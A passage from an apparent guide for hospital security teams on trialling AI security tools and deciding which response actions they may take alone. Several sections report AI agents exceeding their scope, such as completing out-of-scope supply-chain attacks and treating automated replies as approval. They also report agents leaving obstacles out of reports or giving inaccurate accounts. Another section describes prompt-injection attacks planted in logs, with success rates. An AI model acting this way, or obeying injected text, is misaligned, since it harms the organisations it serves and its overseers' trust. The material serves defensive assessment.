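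For an AI agent, the trial should look as much like real operation as possible, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The group can let the agent issue its commands as usual and have separate software block them before they reach any computer. The agent may still notice that a laptop it "isolated" is sending traffic, and propose the same action again. Analysts should count these repeated proposals as one.

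In the invented group, two analysts then judge separately whether each proposal was right, and a third decides if they disagree. None of them sees the tool's score or explanation, because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. The vendor's staff take no part. The analysts may have to phone the ward or check the list of planned maintenance, so some verdicts take days. They judge the action as well as the alert, because a tool that detects a real attack and then isolates the wrong machine has still taken a wrongful action.

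Rhode recommends designing the evaluation before building the model, so that people do not just confirm what they already believe. A buyer can do the same by writing down what counts as a right action before the trial starts. If two analysts each judge every proposal and need 20 minutes for each one, 293 proposals a month will take them about 195 hours in total.

Judging the proposals will not reveal the five attacks that the tool ignored, because those are among the 9,707 alerts on which it did nothing. A random sample of 300 of those alerts has about an 85% chance of containing none of the five. The group should therefore also stage harmless imitation attacks and check whether the tool responds, as Rhode suggests for testing anomaly detectors when nobody has labelled the data.

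The results are much more useful when the group splits them by action and type of system. These are the invented group's figures for one month:

| Proposed action | Proposals | Right | Wrongful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file on a laptop | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Isolate a laptop | 130 | 36 | 94 | 28% |
| Disable an account | 50 | 8 | 42 | 16% |
| Block an internet address | 45 | 5 | 40 | 11% |
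| Isolate a server | 8 | 1 | 7 | 13% |
| All actions | 293 | 95 | 198 | 32% |

The overall 32% doesn't describe any of these actions well. Rhode compares a single score to an exam mark of 95%, which doesn't show whether the student is good at algebra or geometry. Whether 75% is good enough for quarantining files depends on how much harm a wrongful quarantine would do.

Splitting the results also shows where the trial has too little data. If the proposals are independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall precision, based on 293 proposals, is about 27% to 38%. For server isolations, with only eight proposals, the interval is under 1% to 53%. The trial should therefore run until each category the group cares about has enough proposals, and long enough to include events that change how the computers behave, such as the monthly software updates, a holiday weekend and a large data transfer.

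### What a clean record can prove

Some errors are so serious that the group hopes to see none. Even if the tool makes 293 proposals in a month and never proposes isolating the drug-chart server when there is no attack, it might still do so later.

If the tool makes this error at a rate of *x* per proposal and the proposals are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* proposals is (1 − *x*)^*n*. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *x*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *x* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

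For 293 proposals, the limit is 3/293, or about 1%. At that rate, the tool would make the error three times in a typical month. A longer trial lowers the limit, but slowly, because a trial of any length without the error is still compatible with three errors over the next period of the same length. A year without the error is compatible with three a year, and the group would need three such years to show that the rate is no more than one a year.

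Rare actions take especially long to test under this rule. To show that an error affects no more than 1% of server isolations, the group would need 300 isolations without that error. At eight a month, that would take just over three years.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a test of Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that staff have reported as phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or running malware. On 93 real emails, 11 of them malicious, the agent made no mistakes. Microsoft has also published internal measurements on large random samples, which put both the agent's precision and its catch rate at about 80%. An agent that misses one malicious email in five still has a 9% chance of catching 11 in a row. After 11 successes, the exact form of the rule gives an upper limit of 24% for the miss rate, which is above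 the roughly 20% found in the large samples.

Smaller samples are even weaker evidence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a test on six artificial alerts in which an agent scored perfectly and a set of simple rules caught 75% of the attacks. With six alerts, 75% must mean three attacks out of four, so the agent's whole advantage was one alert.

### When one fault produces many errors

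The rule of three assumes that each proposal is an independent test of the tool. This assumption often fails for security tools because a single fault can produce many wrong actions at once, which is called a common-cause error.

In the invented trial, the tool wrongly proposed isolating 94 laptops. Suppose 70 of those proposals came on one evening, when a clinic's computers all installed the same software update. Those 70 proposals would be one mistake repeated. If the month's 293 proposals came from only 60 separate causes, *n* is closer to 60 than to 293. A month with no grave faults is then still compatible with a rate of three a month, and each fault could affect anywhere from one laptop to all 4,000.

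An average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen independently or all at once. In a group of about 4,000 laptops, if each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly isolated in a given month, the group will lose about four laptops a month, and practically never more than 15. If a common fault instead isolates every laptop in one month out of a thousand, the average is still about four a month, but the whole group stops working in that one month and no laptops are lost in the others.

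In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a classifier that reads the raw bytes of a program to decide whether it is malware. At first, it caught 99.9% of malware and flagged only one harmless file in a thousand. Canale then tested it on harmless programs built with a common set of Microsoft development tools, after removing all such programs from its training data. The classifier gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999 out of 1. Another classifier, which looked at the structure of the files, still worked well.

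The first classifier had partly learned to recognise the tools programmers had used, rather than malware. If a hospital's main software supplier switched to tools the classifier had never seen, it could classify many of the supplier's programs as malware on the same day. A higher threshold would not prevent this, because the classifier would give these wrong answers high confidence scores.

A trial can measure a common-cause error only if the cause occurs during the trial. A company that had checked every file McAfee's software quarantined up to 20 April 2010 would have learned nothing about the faulty update that arrived the next day. The assessor can use a trial to estimate how often ordinary errors occur, but has to assume that a common-cause error is possible however good the results are.

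### What tests of AI tools have found

Researchers published several tests of AI on security alerts in 2025 and 2026. Their results vary enormously, partly because they count different things.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 100 network alerts with the recorded traffic and asked whether each alert was genuine. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98 right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96. But half of these alerts were attacks, compared with one in a hundred at the invented group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 attacks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of 8%. At the same rates, it would flag 792 harmless alerts a month at the invented group, and its precision would be 11%. GPT-5 flagged none of the 50 harmless alerts, but by the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about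 6%.

The models did worse on whole investigations. Jajodia and colleagues also gave 11 models 25 incidents, each with several questions to answer from the evidence. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find their own evidence. Each agent started with one alert and had to search the logs before dismissing it or passing it to an analyst. The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts. Its precision, calculated from the published figures, was about 99%, so an assessor who looked only at precision would not have noticed the missed alerts.

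The agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. In 211 of the 602 cases where an agent dismissed an attack, none of its searches had returned any records. This could become a common-cause error in a real organisation. If a log collector stops working, an agent may dismiss every attack that only that collector's logs would have shown.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, in which one agent plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, a second runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict and a fourth decides. It missed 3% of the attack alerts and had a precision of 95%. That is a large improvement, but they tested the system themselves, on one family of datasets. At the invented group's base rate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 45%. The researchers present the system as support for analysts and recommend human review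 of high-impact decisions.

In Canale's study of a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. It did better in a system where fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts. The full system kept 61% of the attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day, which a security team can compare with the time it has to review them. Canale cautions that the simulation has ideal logs, so good results in it are best cases. On one real set of login records, the systems in the study found the test intruders only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day.

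*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested response actions rather than verdicts on alerts. Four models faced a simulated break-in and could search logs, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset accounts while the attacker carried on. Each model had 40 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrongful action in 45% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 82.5%, with Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 in between. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real attack correctly, but they also acted against harmless targets. They took roughly half or more of their actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the target.

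Barnes calls these percentages false-positive rates, but they are shares of runs, not of actions. The models took about 43 wrongful actions for every 100 right ones, a precision of about 70%. That precision doesn't carry over to an ordinary day, because every run contained a real attack and planted text meant to mislead the models. Barnes also lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty level used and doesn't explain how they became 40.

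An agent can also do too little. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on 10 simulated cloud networks after a break-in. The models reliably found the problems that alerts had flagged, but struggled to look for others and to plan a complete clean-up. An incomplete clean-up counts as a missed action, and it is dangerous if staff believe the incident is over.

Models are improving quickly, so newer ones may do better than these tests suggest. In the incidents used by Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 58% of the questions on average and GPT-5 answered 81%. None of the tests counted the wrongful actions of a tool acting alone in a working organisation, so they can't replace the organisation's own trial.

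### What vendors' figures count

Some vendors publish figures from controlled studies, but these usually measure how well people work with the tool rather than how often the tool is wrong. For example, Microsoft's trial had 167 professional analysts sort 25 emails each, some with the agent's help and some without. Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute on a sample where the agent made no mistakes. The figure was 3.1 times assuming that the agent had 80% precision and an 80% catch rate, and that a higher share of the emails were malicious.

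The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without Dropzone AI's investigation tool. Those who used it were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster. Dropzone AI's *AI in the SOC* promotes the study as the first independent benchmark of its kind, with 148 analysts and two investigation scenarios. That is enough analysts to show whether the tool helps people on those two scenarios, but two scenarios are very few for judging how well it works on different attacks. According to a passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study covered escalated alerts in which a person has to confirm a malicious finding. The figures therefore don't show what the tool would do with the thousands of harmless alerts that nobody escalates.

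If a sales presentation quotes a percentage, the assessor should ask the vendor what it is a percentage of, how many cases were tested, how many of those were real attacks and who decided the right answers. If the vendor can supply the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, the assessor can put them into the precision formula with the organisation's own base rate.

### When earlier results stop being valid

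Even a good trial describes the tool and the organisation only as they were at the time, and concept drift gradually makes its results less reliable. In new simulations with familiar types of attack, Canale's full system kept 57% of the attacks. It kept 17% of attacks of types that Canale had held back while tuning it. New attacks can therefore cause many missed actions without any increase in wrongful ones, and staff may not notice.

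Precision can also fall when the tool has not changed. If the invented group had 50 attacks a month instead of 100, precision would drop from 32% to 19% because there would be fewer attacks to catch. The group should track the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately to tell a drop like this apart from drift. Rhode advises repeating the evaluation at planned intervals and after near misses and successful attacks.

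A model update can in effect create a different tool, with different error rates. Tsegai and colleagues ran their four-agent system on the same 300 alerts with five different open models, changing nothing else. They scored each with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and catch rate are both high. The scores ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B, and two much larger models did worse than Qwen. Models with identical scores can also behave differently. Qwen and GPT-4.1 made the same number of each kind of error but disagreed on two alerts.

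After an update, the *n* in the rule of three goes back to zero. The group can replay the alerts from its first trial to see quickly whether the new version does worse on them, but those alerts cover only situations the group has already met. The group needs to run a new trial, again without giving the tool control, before it can rely on the new version as it did on the old one.

The group should ask whether the vendor can change the model without telling customers. If so, a change could invalidate the trial results at any time without anyone at the hospital knowing. The hospital may also be unable to keep the old version. Jajodia and colleagues wanted to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on new tasks, but Anthropic had already retired it.

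## Errors caused by an attacker, and tools that go beyond their task

The error rates from a trial hold only while nobody is trying to make the tool fail. A trial measures an average over the situations that happened to arise. If *p*(*x*) is the share of alerts that come from situation *x*, and *e*(*x*) is the chance that the tool gets that situation wrong, then

measured error rate = sum over all *x* of *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

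An attacker can't easily change *e*(*x*), but can choose *p*(*x*). Suppose the invented hospital group's tool always makes the same mistake in one situation, which normally accounts for one alert in 10,000. The group would see about one such mistake a month, and a short trial might miss it. An attacker who knows about the situation could create it a hundred times in one night. The attacker may not need to experiment on the hospital to find this situation, since anyone who can buy the same product can test it for mistakes in private.

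### Provoking the tool into blocking its own organisation

An attacker may be able to disrupt a hospital by causing its security tool to block a legitimate address. The sender of network traffic fills in the source address, much as the sender of a letter writes the return address, so an attacker can send hostile-looking traffic under someone else's address. If the tool responds by blocking that address, it cuts off the real user. For the invented group, that could be the outside firm that sends the scan reports. Forging works best for traffic that needs no reply, because any reply goes to the real owner of the address.

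An attacker needs even less skill to lock users out of their accounts. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a security tool may disable an account when it sees signs of password guessing. Someone who knows the user names could trigger either response by entering wrong passwords. In its trial, the invented group's tool proposed disabling 50 accounts in a month. An attacker with a staff list might provoke that many proposals in a few minutes.

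Better detection is of limited help because the tool correctly detects the attack and misidentifies only the target.

An attacker can also provoke the tool again as soon as staff have undone the damage. The group gave repeated blocks on internet addresses level 3, because the network team can clear them all together in 30 minutes. But if an attacker provokes a new block each time the team clears the last one, five blocks in a row stop the scan reports for two and a half hours. That exceeds the clinicians' limit, so it counts as level 4.

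### Instructions hidden in the text an agent reads

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a phishing email contains instructions that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Attackers can easily put such text in security logs. A failed login records the attempted user name, and a web request records the requested address and the browser name sent with it. The attacker chooses all of these. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore treats logs as untrusted input, and notes that decoys (fake files or systems set up to attract intruders) increase the exposure. An intruder who can write to a decoy can put any text there and expect the defender's tools to read it.

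Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well this works. They generated artificial security logs, 120 of them malicious in each test, and added an instruction to each malicious log. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then classified the logs, summarised them or recommended a response. The researchers tried four kinds of instruction against four levels of defence.

Simply telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never got a malicious log classified as harmless. Falsely claiming to be from the security team got 68% of malicious logs classified as harmless when the model had no special defences. Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a harmless verdict, produced a misleading summary in 96% of cases. These summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None explicitly labelled the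 log harmless, so a check that looked only for wrong labels would have missed them.

Averaged over all the attacks and tasks, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which limited the model to a fixed set of answers. That average understates the danger because it includes kinds of instruction that almost never worked, and an attacker would use the one that works best. Against the strongest defence, the best instruction still succeeded in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. For classification, a simpler defence that marked the log fields as untrusted data worked better than the strongest one against the false claim of authority, letting only 15% through.

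Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that the plain "ignore your instructions" attack would succeed 92% of the time, but the real model resisted it completely. A vendor that tests its product only against this well-known attack is testing the easiest case.

The study tested one small, older model on artificial logs, and the model could not take any action. Every attack in it aimed to hide an intrusion, which leads to missed actions. An attacker may instead want the tool to take a harmful action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which specially written requests left misleading entries in the monitoring data of agents that run IT systems. The agents acted on those entries and compromised the groups of servers they were managing. A filter that took account of the data's structure blocked the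 attacks without harming normal performance. The paper's short account gives no success rate for the attacks, and a buyer would want to know whether the attackers had a chance to adapt to the filter.

The invented group can add harmless planted text to the simulated attacks in its trial. It should run the trial on its real logs, because the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that agents tested on tidy logs may not warrant the same autonomy on messy ones. A successful result would show only that the tool resisted the text the testers thought of.

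### Taking over the tool's credentials

An intruder who has the tool's credentials can send commands straight to the computers without deceiving the tool. The model's precision then doesn't matter, because the model makes no decision. In the McAfee failure of 2010, a central management product helped spread a faulty update. An intruder could use the same kind of product to disable computers.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations never change them, share them between several agents or protect them poorly. Commands sent under the agent's identity look legitimate in the logs, so staff may take longer to notice the intrusion. Some systems check permissions only when they start up, so an intruder may be able to keep using a permission after the organisation has withdrawn it. An intruder may not need to steal keys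 at all if the agent accepts requests from people with fewer permissions than it has, which the agencies call the "confused deputy" pattern.

For the invented group, the worst case is an intruder who isolates all 4,000 laptops at once. The intruder could use the same credentials to release infected laptops that the tool had correctly isolated. Cancelling the credentials stops the intruder but may prevent staff from releasing laptops through the console. They would then have to make the 50 hours of visits calculated earlier. The group needs to find out before an attack whether it can cancel one set of credentials and still send commands with another.

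Breaking into a network far enough to reach such credentials used to require skilled people. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had done so in a well-protected simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the target Windows systems in every completed run. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

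AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the NCSC, cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An assessor who gave credential theft a low probability because it needs an expert should reconsider that score.

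### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent may also take actions outside its task when no attacker is involved. In September 2026, AISI gave OpenAI models a simulated security test with limits on what they could attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, meaning that it planted malicious code in software that others would install. That software was outside the test's limits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

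AISI then made the limits more explicit by telling the model that it could target only certain listed systems inside the local environment, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

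No real systems were at risk, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on a real network. But agents have also exceeded their limits outside simulations. In a report on its own cyber tests in July, AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so the total greatly overstates the number of independent errors.

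In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra appeared safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of AISI's result. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A buyer who saw only one of the two tests would choose a different model depending on which test it was. The tests set different tasks, so both results can be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

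Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Buyers of defence tools face the same trade-off, because an agent persistent enough to find every infected computer may also look for a way around a refusal.

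OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). According to its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In a hospital, the agent could report that it had contained an intrusion without mentioning two laptops it had failed to isolate.

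None of these percentages applies to a commercial defence product, because AISI's models had an attacker's task and no classifiers, while a product may use another model, give it fewer tools and add its own restrictions. The tests show that a written instruction is not a dependable limit, since a capable model sometimes broke one that AISI had deliberately made clearer. An assessor should not count a line in the agent's instructions such as "never isolate a server" as a safeguard. *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* (Damore) reports that the NCSC likewise advises organisations not to rely solely on an agent's built-in safeguards. The automated replies in AISI's test are also a reason to ask the vendor what reply the agent receives if it asks for approval and nobody answers.

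### Scoring the worst permitted action

An assessor can weigh the damage from ordinary errors against their measured frequency. Trials cannot measure how often an attacker will cause errors, because that depends on what the attacker wants, and they cannot reliably measure how often an agent will exceed its task. In both of these cases, the assessor should assume that the worst action the tool's permissions allow will happen at the worst time, and score the risk by the damage alone.

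An attacker's ability to provoke errors changes the order of the invented group's list. In the earlier failure analysis, wrongly isolating the drug-chart server scored 8 and ranked below wrongly isolating a ward laptop, which scored 10, because the server error's probability was rated only 1. If an attacker can provoke that error, its probability rating becomes 5 and its score rises to 40.

The worst time may be three in the morning, when the one person who can restore the server is asleep, or the middle of a medicine round. It may also be during a real intrusion, when many disabled accounts would keep the security team busy and might lock some of them out. The group should recalculate the time needed to undo each action under these conditions.

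The next table applies the assumption to the group's five remaining actions, for a tool that runs on playbooks or a classifier.

| Action | Earlier severity: once / repeated | Severity if an attacker chooses | Least access the attacker might need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable an account | 3 / 4 | 4 | User names and a login page open to the internet |
| Block an internet address | 3 / 3 | 4 | A way to send traffic with a false source address |
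| Isolate a server | 4 / 4 | 4 | Control of one program on the server |
| Isolate a laptop | 1 / 4 | 4, by isolating all of them | The tool's credentials |
| Quarantine a file on a laptop | 2 / 4 | 4, by removing a Windows file from all of them | The tool's credentials |

Every action now reaches severity level 4, so the group should use the last column to decide where to start. If the tool is an AI agent, the attacker might be able to trigger any action its permissions allow just by getting text into something it reads. Permission limits and checks outside the model can lower the scores again, but the group should first record the scores without those safeguards.

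On its own, this assumption might rule out almost any tool, even though an intruder who controls the whole network can stop a hospital without the tool's help. The group should therefore ask how much the tool adds to what an attacker could already do. The power to isolate laptops adds little for an intruder who already has administrative control of all of them. But a stranger on the internet who can stop the laboratory results by typing wrong passwords gains a great deal, so the group should deal with account disabling first.

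## Deciding which actions the tool may take alone

The invented hospital group now has a severity score for each action, and its trial has measured the tool's precision on each one. It can combine these using two rules. Under the threshold rule, the group compares the average harm from letting the tool act alone with the average harm from waiting for a person. The survivability rule bars the tool from taking some actions alone, however well they do on average.

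### The threshold rule

For one type of action, such as isolating a laptop, let *p* be the tool's precision, which the group measured in its trial, and *C* the cost of a wrongful action. *B* is the loss the group avoids when the tool responds to a real attack at once instead of waiting for a person to approve. Assume for now that the person always decides correctly.

If the tool acts alone, each proposal has a chance *p* of saving *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of costing *C*. Acting alone is therefore better on average when

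*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The rule comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to treat a patient before being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic formula as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same threshold, with *H* in place of *C*.

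The next table works through two actions in the invented group, using the trial's overall precision of 32%.

| | Isolate a laptop | Isolate the patient-records server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful action, *C* | £400 | £150,000 |
| Loss avoided by acting at once, *B* | £6,000 | £250,000 |
| Threshold, *C* / (*B* + *C*) | 6% | 37.5% |
| Average result per proposal if the tool acts alone | £1,648 gained | £22,000 lost |
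| Decision | The tool may act | A person approves |

The laptop threshold is so low that the group would break even if the tool wrongly isolated 15 laptops for every one it isolated correctly. The trial's separate figures for each action, 28% for laptops and 13% for servers, lead to the same two decisions.

*B* is the easiest figure to get wrong because it covers only the loss caused by waiting, not the total loss from the attack. If the tool detects an intruder too late for even an instant response to help, *B* is zero and the threshold is 100%. *B* also depends on how quickly people respond. If adding an analyst to the night shift halved *B* for the records server, the threshold would rise to 55%. The group may therefore want different permissions for day and night.

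Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula assumes the probability and the outcomes are independent, which may not be true for a security tool. A records server looks most like a victim of ransomware when it is copying large numbers of files, which may also be when an interruption does the most damage. The group should therefore estimate *C* for the times when the tool tends to be wrong, rather than for an average hour.

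The tool's stated confidence is no substitute for *p*. Canale checked the stated confidence of two language models using the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer wrongly passes half of the bad proposals. The group will then suffer half of the wrongful actions even if it waits for approval, so only the other half count against letting the tool act alone. Replacing *C* with *C*/2 gives a new threshold for the records server:

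75,000 / (250,000 + 75,000) = 23%

At 32% precision, the tool should now isolate the server on its own, even though the tool itself hasn't improved. The next table compares the average loss per proposal with that of an ideal defender, who would act immediately on every real attack and never otherwise.

| Who decides | Loss from waiting | Loss from wrongful actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | £0 | £102,000 | £102,000 |
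| A reviewer who passes no bad proposals | £80,000 | £0 | £80,000 |
| A reviewer who passes half of them | £80,000 | £51,000 | £131,000 |

Removing the poor reviewer saves £29,000 per proposal, but making the review reliable saves £51,000, so the flip mainly supports improving the review. It supports automation only if the group tries to improve the review and fails. At these costs, review breaks even when the reviewer passes about 22% of bad proposals, so the group needs to measure its reviewers' performance before using either threshold.

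The trial's own figure for servers, 13%, gives the same answer even with the poor reviewer. But that figure comes from only eight proposals, and its confidence interval includes both thresholds.

Even a careful review can be useless if it can't change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) introduced a version of the rule with two thresholds, in which doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order a test only in between. In an example from the National Academies Press, an abnormal exercise test raises a patient's probability of disease to 98%, while a normal one leaves it at 76%. Many doctors would not use the test for diagnosis because the result changes so little. Similarly, a review by an analyst who sees only the tool's summary may delay the action without being able to change the decision.

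Whether the tool should act alone also depends on how much of a burden it is to ask a person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or consult a person who answers correctly 80% of the time. When the burden of asking is small, the robot should ask unless its diagnoses are right at least 82% of the time. As the burden grows, that threshold falls to 59% and then 24%, and eventually the robot should never ask.

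The group could use a second AI model to review each proposal in seconds, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this overlap in software development by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. The group could run the same comparison on its tool. If an AI reviewer passed 20% of planted bad proposals but 60% of the tool's own bad proposals, the group should use 60% in the threshold rule. Ghanem notes that models from different vendors may still share training data, so a reviewer from another vendor may still repeat the tool's mistakes.

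### The survivability rule

The average outcome is a poor guide when one possible outcome could end the organisation. Suppose a tool saves a hospital group £2 million every year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a £100 million disaster. On average, the group gains £1 million a year. But if it has only £30 million in reserve, the disaster would force it to close, and it could not recover the loss through later savings. Over 20 years, the chance of closure is about 18%. Only an organisation that spreads the risk widely, such as an insurer covering a thousand such groups, could rely on the average.

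The costs in the threshold rule also stop being valid when many actions go wrong together. Wrongly isolating one laptop costs £400, but wrongly isolating all 4,000 would cost far more than £1.6 million (4,000 × £400). A nurse whose laptop is isolated can borrow another, but if every laptop is isolated, the hospital has to turn patients away while technicians spend 50 hours repairing the laptops.

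The group therefore adds a second rule that it will not let the tool take alone any action whose worst case exceeds what the group can survive, even if its average harm is low. A company might define survival as staying solvent. The invented group instead sets its limit at level 4 on its severity scale, because a patient could die in an incident that the hospital would survive.

For this rule, the worst case is the worst outcome the tool's permissions allow, including outcomes an attacker could provoke. All five of the group's remaining actions reached level 4 by that standard, so the group could not let the tool take any of them alone. To hand one over, the group has to restrict it by excluding dangerous targets, limiting how long the action lasts or capping how many times the tool can take it. These limits count only if software outside the tool enforces them.

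*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule with a similar structure. An agent must ask a person if its confidence is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the action costs more than a set budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the agent must ask before taking an irreversible action, however confident it is.

Canale tested a policy of this kind on a model that sorted alerts. The model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the alert's separate risk score was below 0.9. The policy kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model would otherwise have closed, but it added 4.6 false alarms a day. The model still closed the other 17, so the group can't assume that a limit works just because it is fixed.

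### The permission table

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they give no formula for doing so. In the invented group's version, precision covers likelihood, while the severity level and *C* cover impact. Reversibility affects both the severity level and *C*, because an action that takes longer to undo does more damage.

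The agencies also specify that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. If the agent decided, it might label a dangerous action as routine, and an intruder could plant text to encourage this. No agent should take a high-impact action without prior approval, and a request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

The group estimated *B* and *C* for its other actions and put the results of both rules in one table. For a staff account, for example, it used £4,000 and £1,000, which gives a threshold of 20%. The trial did not measure precision separately for each type of target, so each precision figure covers the whole action.

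| Action and target | Worst level, with outside limits | Precision needed | Precision in trial | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an ordinary file on a laptop | 2 | 9% | 75% | Tool acts alone, up to a cap |
| Quarantine a file Windows needs | 4 | Any is too low | 75% | Person approves |
| Isolate an office or ward laptop | 2 | 6% | 28% | Tool acts alone, up to a cap |
| Isolate a laptop in an operating theatre | 4 | Any is too low | 28% | Person approves |
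| Block an unfamiliar internet address | 2 | 3% | 11% | Tool acts alone; the block ends after an hour |
| Block the firm that sends scan reports | 4 | Any is too low | 11% | Person approves |
| Disable a staff account | 3 | 20% | 16% | Person approves |
| Isolate a server that no clinical service uses | 2 | 5% | 13% | Person approves until there is more evidence |
| Isolate the patient-records server | 3 | 37.5% | 13% | Person approves |
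| Isolate the drug-chart or blood-fridge server | 4 | Any is too low | 13% | Person approves |

The group could not make a single decision about whether to let the tool "isolate computers", because the same action can have different permissions in different cases. For the non-clinical server, one of the tool's eight proposals was right. That 13% is above the required 5%, but with so few proposals, the true figure could be under 1%.

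The tool's precision in disabling staff accounts falls just short of the threshold. Even if it rose to 25%, the group should hesitate to let the tool take this action alone, because an attacker could push the precision far lower for a night by entering wrong passwords.

The table also needs a default for anything it doesn't list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows approved ones and sends everything else to a person. The forbidden actions should include changing the tool's own limits. The approved list reduces the number of requests people receive, which matters because people who get too many start approving them by reflex. According to the paper, very fine categories become a burden to maintain, so the group sorts its 300 servers into a few types instead of giving each one a row.

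### Widening and withdrawing control

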